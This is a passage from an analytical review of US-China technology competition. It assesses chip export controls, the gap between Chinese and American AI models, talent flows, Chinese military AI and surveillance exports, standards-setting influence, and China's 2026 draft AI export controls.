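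China began producing its own immersion DUV machines in 2026, Li (2026) reported that July in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*. These machines can make chips down to 7 nm. China is further from producing EUV machines. James found that a Chinese prototype had yet to make a chip. In October, a Shanghai start-up showed an EUV light source with an output of 15 watts, but commercial machines need hundreds. In *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, Li (2026) estimated that the system was three to five years from mass production.

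### Did the controls slow China down?

China's shortage of advanced chips is the best evidence that export controls have slowed its chipmaking. Chinese companies want far more of these chips than SMIC can make, and SMIC cannot buy the machines that would let it catch up with TSMC. Without the controls, foreign suppliers could have sold SMIC those machines, and it has plenty of state money to pay for them.

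The argument that controls sped up self-sufficiency starts from the same shortage. James argues that American sanctions gave SMIC a captive market, and its quarterly profit nearly tripled to $479.2 million. In the following quarter, China accounted for 90.8 per cent of its sales, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. Ma cites industry observers who say that China's switch to domestic chips is now irreversible, whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. But a state newspaper has an interest in calling the controls futile, and if the switch would happen either way, the controls can hardly be its main cause. China was aiming for independence in chips by 2030 well before the October rules, and an AI boom would have raised SMIC's sales in any case.

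Limits on chip sales probably sent Chinese customers to SMIC, while limits on equipment probably kept SMIC from serving them all. Khan and Flynn feared a similar outcome if chip controls came too early.

Washington has since changed its policy on chips several times. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but older AI chip, and began to judge applications case by case. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that by 11 May the department had approved 879,868 H200s and similar chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter, but by November it had stopped shipping them despite the approvals, according to Deccan Chronicle's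 *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

The approved buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, all of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. Khan and Flynn's plan relied on selling to civilian customers and refusing military ones, which is difficult when a large cloud company can be both.

Chinese firms had also been renting American chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence when such a centre provides "significant" computing power to a company with headquarters in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for most advanced chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary saw a higher-than-normal risk of diversion in those countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves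 to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

It is unsettled whether the US will tighten its chip restrictions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place". Nine days later, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett promised tighter ones if the government confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026).

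*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by the research firm Rhodium Group, compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms, at home or abroad. It estimates that if Washington lets China rent American chips through American cloud companies, the US advantage would peak at 7 times in 2027 and fall by 2030 to 5 times, or to 3 times if China succeeds in expanding its own chip production. With strict and well-enforced controls, the advantage would reach 12 times in 2027. By 2030 it would be 17 times if Chinese production grows slowly and 5 times if it grows fast.

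The benefit of strict controls therefore depends largely on whether they make Chinese production grow faster. If strict controls led to fast growth and looser ones to slow growth, the United States would have the same fivefold advantage in 2030 under either policy. If Chinese production grew at the same pace under both, strict controls would leave the United States further ahead. China's long-standing plans for self-reliance suggest that the pace would be the same, although SMIC's profits show that the controls helped it somewhat.

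### The gap between Chinese and American models

The gap in AI models is much smaller than the gap in chips. In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026), AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. He used benchmark scores collected by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so his figure leaves out models that American companies have not released.

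Khan and Flynn expected exclusive control of advanced chips to prevent China from developing many dangerous technologies. A three-month gap makes that look doubtful, but control was never exclusive, because Chinese firms bought, rented and in some cases allegedly smuggled American chips. They can also narrow the gap by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Tao cites a CNBC report that limits on distillation, together with tighter access to Nvidia's chips, could widen the gap through 2027. If they do, that will be better evidence for chip controls than any so far.

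### The competition for researchers

*China's Approach to Tech Talent Competition* (Zwetsloot, 2020) examines China's efforts to educate more scientists at home, bring back those who have gone abroad and recruit foreigners.

Education had produced the clearest results. Chinese universities awarded 360,000 undergraduate degrees in science and engineering in 2000 and 1.7 million in 2015. Quality was harder to judge, because Chinese officials often counted two- and three-year technician courses as engineering degrees. One study found that only about a quarter of the 1.34 million engineering graduates China reported for 2006 went into jobs or further study suited to a qualified graduate. Zwetsloot could find no comparable study of later years.

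Bringing people back was more difficult. The Thousand Talents Plan, which offered returning scientists high salaries and research money, had a target of 2,000 recruits in ten years and got about 7,000. But about 90 per cent of Chinese students who earned AI doctorates in the United States stayed there, and the rate held steady from 2014 to 2018. Zwetsloot points out that more people could still have gone home, because the number of students was rising. Those who stayed away often cited the importance of political connections in Chinese careers, along with internet censorship and lower pay. Foreigners were even harder to attract, and a separate programme for them enrolled only 390 scientists and engineers in its first ten years.

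Like Doshi, Zwetsloot warned that if the United States imposed broad visa restrictions, it would lose scientists it had been able to attract and keep. Chinese strategists had written that such restrictions gave China an opportunity. Students whom the United States turned away could also train in Britain or Australia, so restrictions it imposed alone would achieve little. He wanted narrower checks that made better use of public information. For example, several researchers whom American prosecutors accused of hiding jobs at Chinese universities had listed those jobs on their published papers.

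Later figures support what he said about people already in America. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. The Hinrich Foundation, which studies trade, found that China still struggles to attract foreigners with no earlier connection to the country, and does worse as the level of expertise rises.

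The larger change is among researchers who never leave China. The research group MacroPolo tracked authors at a leading AI conference and found that the share working in China rose from 11 per cent in 2019 to 28 per cent in 2022, while the share working in the United States fell from 59 to 42 per cent. The share with a first degree from China grew from 29 to 47 per cent over the same period. Zwetsloot's 90 per cent figure could not reflect this change because it covered only people who had gone to the United States for a doctorate.

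The Quincy Institute argued in March 2026 that overly broad restrictions push researchers elsewhere and speed up China's efforts to build its own capacity. It favours open recruitment with strict safeguards in a few sensitive fields, much as Zwetsloot did. The MacroPolo figures mean that American visa policy now affects a smaller part of China's AI workforce than it did when Zwetsloot wrote. They do not show that American restrictions caused the shift, since China's universities had been expanding for two decades and its AI companies were offering more good jobs.

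## Open-source reports and expert opinion on AI weapons, surveillance and standards

China's military publishes no list of its autonomous weapons, so *"AI weapons" in Chinese military innovation* (Kania, 2020) relies on public sources: leaders' speeches, a defence white paper, military newspapers, technical papers and the products that Chinese arms companies have exhibited.

### AI weapons

In 2011 the official dictionary of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), defined an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. Kania found no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded a weapon that fully met this definition, though several systems came close. Chinese engineers had worked for years on missiles that recognise their targets, the army had reportedly converted old tanks to run by remote control or with some autonomy,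 and the navy had used an underwater glider in a 2018 exercise in the South China Sea.

Such a weapon could have existed despite Kania's finding. She thought the PLA's real capabilities very likely went well beyond what open sources could reveal, and an observer can't tell from a drone's appearance how autonomous it is. Open sources can also overstate capabilities, because state media may mislead on purpose and arms companies exaggerate. In 2019 the American defence secretary, Mark Esper, warned that Chinese firms were selling drones to the Middle East "advertised as capable of full autonomy", but advertising doesn't establish what the drones could do. Kania had firmer evidence on exports. Chinese companies had made more than 90 per cent of the world's armed drone sales, and one had opened factories in Pakistan, Myanmar and Saudi Arabia.

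China's diplomats said at United Nations talks in April 2018 that they wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. They gave such weapons five characteristics:

- they are lethal;
- no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task;
- nobody can stop them once they have started;
- they kill indiscriminately, whatever the conditions or targets;
- they learn from their surroundings and expand their abilities beyond human expectations.

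If a weapon must have all five features in China's definition, the ban would cover almost nothing that a military wants to build. Kania notes that no military seems interested in a weapon it cannot stop, and that a weapon with indiscriminate effects would already violate the law of war. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon much more broadly, as one that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. A drone that hunts for radars by itself but has an abort button is therefore autonomous under the American definition but exempt under the Chinese one. Kania concluded that China wanted to appear to support a ban while continuing to develop these weapons. The wording supports her conclusion, though she adds that the other major powers were no keener to accept limits on themselves.

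She also warned that the PLA might hurry to gain an advantage and deploy weapons that were unsafe, untested or unreliable in real conditions. The PLA had no recent combat experience and had published no policy on testing such weapons. But Kania found no clear evidence that it was more willing than other militaries to remove humans from decisions. The Party insists on "absolute command" of the army, so its leaders may not want to hand control to individual officers, let alone machines. Some Chinese military scientists had also begun to write about safety. Her warning concerns an incentive that any military in a rivalry faces. She proposed that the United States and China talk about how they test these systems.

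Later researchers have turned to procurement records. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), CSET analysed nearly 3,000 AI-related contract notices that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes were still the leading suppliers, but universities and younger private firms had also won many contracts. These notices are better evidence of what the PLA is buying than models displayed at arms fairs, but they seldom reveal how much a finished weapon does without a human.

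### Surveillance exports

Surveillance systems are easier to trace because the cities that buy them often announce it. For *Dealing with demand for China's global surveillance exports*, Greitens (2020) led a team that searched company, government and media reports in English, French, Spanish and Chinese. They found that at least 80 countries had adopted Chinese policing platforms between 2008 and 2019, most of them in the last few years. A platform combines cameras, police records, and face and number-plate recognition in a command centre, so the team did not count cities that had only bought Chinese cameras.

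Earlier studies by Western research groups had covered between 18 and 52 countries. Huawei claimed that its "safe city" systems served more than 700 cities in over 100 countries and regions, but it declined to give Greitens a list of the countries. Since Huawei had a commercial reason to exaggerate, she thought the true figure was somewhere between its count and the Western ones.

Countries that were strategically important to China or had high crime were more likely to adopt the platforms. The Philippines is an example of both. During Xi's visit in 2018, its government agreed to a 12,000-camera system that was meant to cut crime by 15 per cent, and a Chinese state bank was to lend about 94 per cent of the money. Philippine legislators worried about the security of the data, but the interior secretary said Filipinos would manage all of it.

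A country's level of democracy had little to do with whether it adopted the technology. France and Germany had such projects, as did Uganda, Pakistan, Laos and Saudi Arabia. The adoption data don't show how police use the platforms, and a country counts as an adopter whether one city or the whole police force uses one. Greitens called rigorous evidence on the effects outside China "thin to nonexistent". Sellers pointed to falling crime in Kenya and Ecuador, while critics pointed to political surveillance in Uganda, Zambia and Ecuador. Both accounts could be true, since police can use the same system to catch thieves and to track the opposition.

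Two Brookings scholars drew different worries from her finding in a written exchange that Hass, Kim and colleagues (2021) published that December. Chris Meserole thought it showed that the usual fear, that China exports its system of government along with its cameras, was partly misplaced. He worried instead that whenever a Chinese company wins a contract, the United States and Europe lose the chance to insist on transparency and accountability as the supplier. Jessica Brandt said that the weak link with democracy was "exactly what has me so concerned". She thought China needed only to make the world safe for its own outlook, not convert it to authoritarianism, and that customers with any kind of political system could help it do that.

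Meserole's argument depends on democratic suppliers using their leverage, which they don't always do. Cameron Kerry, a former acting commerce secretary, mentioned in the same exchange that Washington had just blacklisted NSO, the Israeli maker of the phone-hacking software Pegasus. Brandt's concern is harder to test because she named no particular harm. Kerry still cited the old figure of 18 countries more than a year after Greitens had found 80.

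Greitens has since written more broadly, with two colleagues, about surveillance technology and other means of social and political control that China provides abroad. The Strauss Center announced their report in *China's Authoritarian Exports* (2025).

### Technical standards

Greitens also cited a *Financial Times* report that Chinese companies had made every submission on surveillance standards to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, since 2016. The ITU had approved half of them. Doshi gave senators more examples in his July 2020 testimony. ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, had proposed a design for street lights with room for video monitoring. Other proposals would have required facial recognition systems to store unnecessary personal data or given the internet a new architecture that made censorship easier. He also cited Lenovo, a Chinese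 computer maker that had voted for a standard American companies supported. After nationalists attacked Lenovo, its leaders apologised online in 2018 and declared that Chinese companies should unite.

Most of these were proposals, which often fail. The internet architecture was evidently "New IP", a set of ideas that Huawei promoted. According to the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports an open internet, two ITU groups declined to take it up in December 2020, but parts of it kept returning as new proposals. The Internet Governance Project (2020), an academic group, thought the alarm was overdone because New IP was not a defined protocol. Lenovo's apology is more telling because it shows political pressure reaching a company that was supposed to vote on technical merit. *Three Takeaways From China's New Standards Strategy* (Sheehan, Blumenthal and Nelson, 2021) mentions reports that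 Chinese participants had been forced to vote for Huawei's proposals, but says that nobody knows how common this is.

Doshi wrongly said, without giving a source, that China had released its "China Standard 2035 Plan" that year. China Standards 2035 was a two-year research project that began in 2018. Wei (2022) reports in *China's National Standardization Development Outline* that China's standards agency issued a work programme in March 2020 that drew on the project and proposed a national strategy. The Party and the government published that strategy, the Outline, on 10 October 2021, more than a year after Doshi testified.

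Sheehan and colleagues report that ministries and local standards offices fiercely resisted the project's recommendations. The Outline left out the work programme's call for closer links between military and civilian standards. It also gave companies a larger part in writing standards, though Sheehan and colleagues expected this to strengthen the state's system, not replace it. The Outline aimed to align 85 per cent of Chinese standards with international ones. Sheehan and colleagues advised giving that number little weight, because officials can adjust what counts as alignment. Still, the target contrasts with China's approach in the 1990s, when it deliberately wrote different standards to keep foreign products out.

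Doshi's larger claim, that China was gaining influence over standards, has held up well. In 2021 China ran 69 committee secretariats at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), one of the largest standards bodies, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). A secretariat helps set a committee's agenda. By March 2025 China ran 90, according to Clingendael, a Dutch research institute. It also took part in 778 committees, more than any other country Clingendael listed. Clingendael ranks China second for secretariats, but by its own figures China is third, behind Germany with 134 and the United States with 92.

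China's official totals are harder to use. *Major Outcomes of China's International Standardization During 14th Five-Year Plan*, a summary by SESEC, a European standards office in China, gives both 532 and 1,079 as the number of international standards that China led in the period. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) attributes its count of 78 AI standards to an official. Of these, 29 deal with general matters such as data governance and security, and 49 with particular uses such as smart cities and manufacturing.

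None of these counts measures whether a standard is good or whether anyone uses it. China pays companies to lead standards work, and committee members told Clingendael that the large number of Chinese submissions can slow them down. SESEC's list of recent successes includes standards for battery materials and care robots for the elderly. These look more like ordinary industrial policy than the export of censorship, although standards for smart cities could raise concerns similar to Doshi's about street lights.

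### The December 2021 exchange

Ryan Hass, Patricia Kim and Emilie Kimball, who then led Global China, asked ten Brookings colleagues for their "best judgments" on technology and the rivalry with China. The contributors offered almost no new data and were all affiliated with Brookings, so their agreement on a point does not independently confirm it. The exchange is useful for its arguments, some of which can now be compared with events.

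Melanie Sisson denied that the United States and China were competing "over or for technology". She wrote that inventions spread quickly in an open world economy, so what matters is how governments use them. She thought China knew what it wanted technology for, including control of its citizens and influence abroad, while the United States did not. Amy Nelson believed that the two countries were competing for primacy, the ability to "get there first", because superior technology brings military advantages. Meserole replied that a lead helps a military only if it can use the technology.

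Events since then support Nelson on chipmaking machines and Sisson on AI models. China cannot buy the most advanced machines and is at a real disadvantage without them, much as Nelson would expect. AI models have spread in the way Sisson described, with Chinese developers only months behind. Sisson had allowed for an exception if governments became much more protectionist, and American chip controls followed within a year.

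The scholars also debated bifurcation, the splitting of world technology into separate Chinese and Western markets, rules or standards. Joshua Meltzer distinguished several forms, saying that the internet's basic protocols were still shared, but Chinese users already saw different content, the two technology markets were separating, and China's new data laws and its own standards could divide the rules as well. He thought this hurt technology companies on both sides, because a smaller market reduces sales and money for research.

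David Dollar, an economist, agreed that bifurcation would slow innovation and the growth of American living standards. He accepted it for sensitive technology, but doubted that governments could restrict those areas without restricting too much else. One reason for doubt is that defence's share of the world's research spending has fallen from 36 per cent to 3.1 per cent, according to Pavneet Singh, so much of the technology that armies want comes from companies with civilian customers. Kerry wanted precise restrictions based on concrete risks. He had barred Huawei and ZTE from tests for American emergency networks about ten years earlier, and thought the case against them had become much stronger.

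The three agreed on protecting some things but disagreed mildly about how well a government can choose them. None of them estimated what bifurcation would cost or how much security it would add, so they could not settle whether the security would justify the cost.

Thomas Wright argued against a single bloc of "techno-democracies" because it would move at the pace of its slowest member, and governments might hold up one issue to get their way on another. He preferred overlapping coalitions, each with its own agenda, which China would also find harder to undermine. Kerry compared these coalitions to the internet, which keeps working when one link fails. Even the four members of the Quad (the United States, Australia, India and Japan) can want different things, according to Nelson. India, for instance, wanted to develop weapons jointly, while the United States was used to selling them.

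No one in the exchange defended a single alliance, so Wright's argument against it was not really tested there. The chip controls of 2023 gave his argument some support. Washington needed only Japan and the Netherlands to help restrict the most important chipmaking machines, and a large bloc would have added members with nothing to restrict. A large bloc would be more useful for a common policy on privacy or standards, which becomes more valuable as more countries adopt it.

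### Race language and China's draft export controls

Nelson's "get there first" and the earlier image of a "superpower marathon" both describe the competition as a race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, objected to this language in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argued that American talk of a race with China to superhuman AI went well beyond the evidence that China was racing. He warned that such talk could bring about a real race by giving companies and governments a reason to neglect safety and by making cooperation look naive.

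Kania wrote in her essay that the Pentagon may have led China to redouble its own efforts by announcing the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to stay ahead of rivals through new technology. China's 2019 defence white paper warned of "technology surprise" and a widening gap between generations of weapons, and American announcements would feed that fear. She advised the Pentagon to be more careful about what it disclosed.

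The usual reply is that China had its own reasons to compete. Its 2017 AI plan called for military uses of the technology, and Doshi and colleagues found that Xi had warned about dependence on foreign technology years before the trade war. Sisson saw little reason for China to change course in response to American technology policy. This is a good argument against the view that softer language would end the competition, but it does not answer Ó hÉigeartaigh's point about safety, because two countries with their own reasons to compete can still frighten each other into moving too fast.

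On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own, which would ban or restrict the export of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The ban would cover AI models trained on the state's most sensitive data and AI agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would also cover technology for generating malicious code, as Deccan Chronicle's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026) reports.

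Chinese officials discussed new limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai before July. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that concern about powerful American models such as Anthropic's Mythos had made officials more eager to protect Chinese ones. This fits the idea that each side's advances alarm the other. Officials say the revision is routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. Analysts told Global Times that China is revising the controls because it now has technology of its own worth protecting.

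The draft is a case of what Meltzer called bifurcation through rules. Trivium China, a research firm, observed in July that Beijing was moving to limit exports of its open models just as Washington was moving to limit their entry into the United States. But the split would be far from complete, because the draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology and leaves out access through programming interfaces, which let customers use a model that stays on its owner's computers. It also exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licences for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Foreign companies could therefore keep using Chinese AI over the internet, but they might have more trouble getting the next generation of models to run on their own machines.
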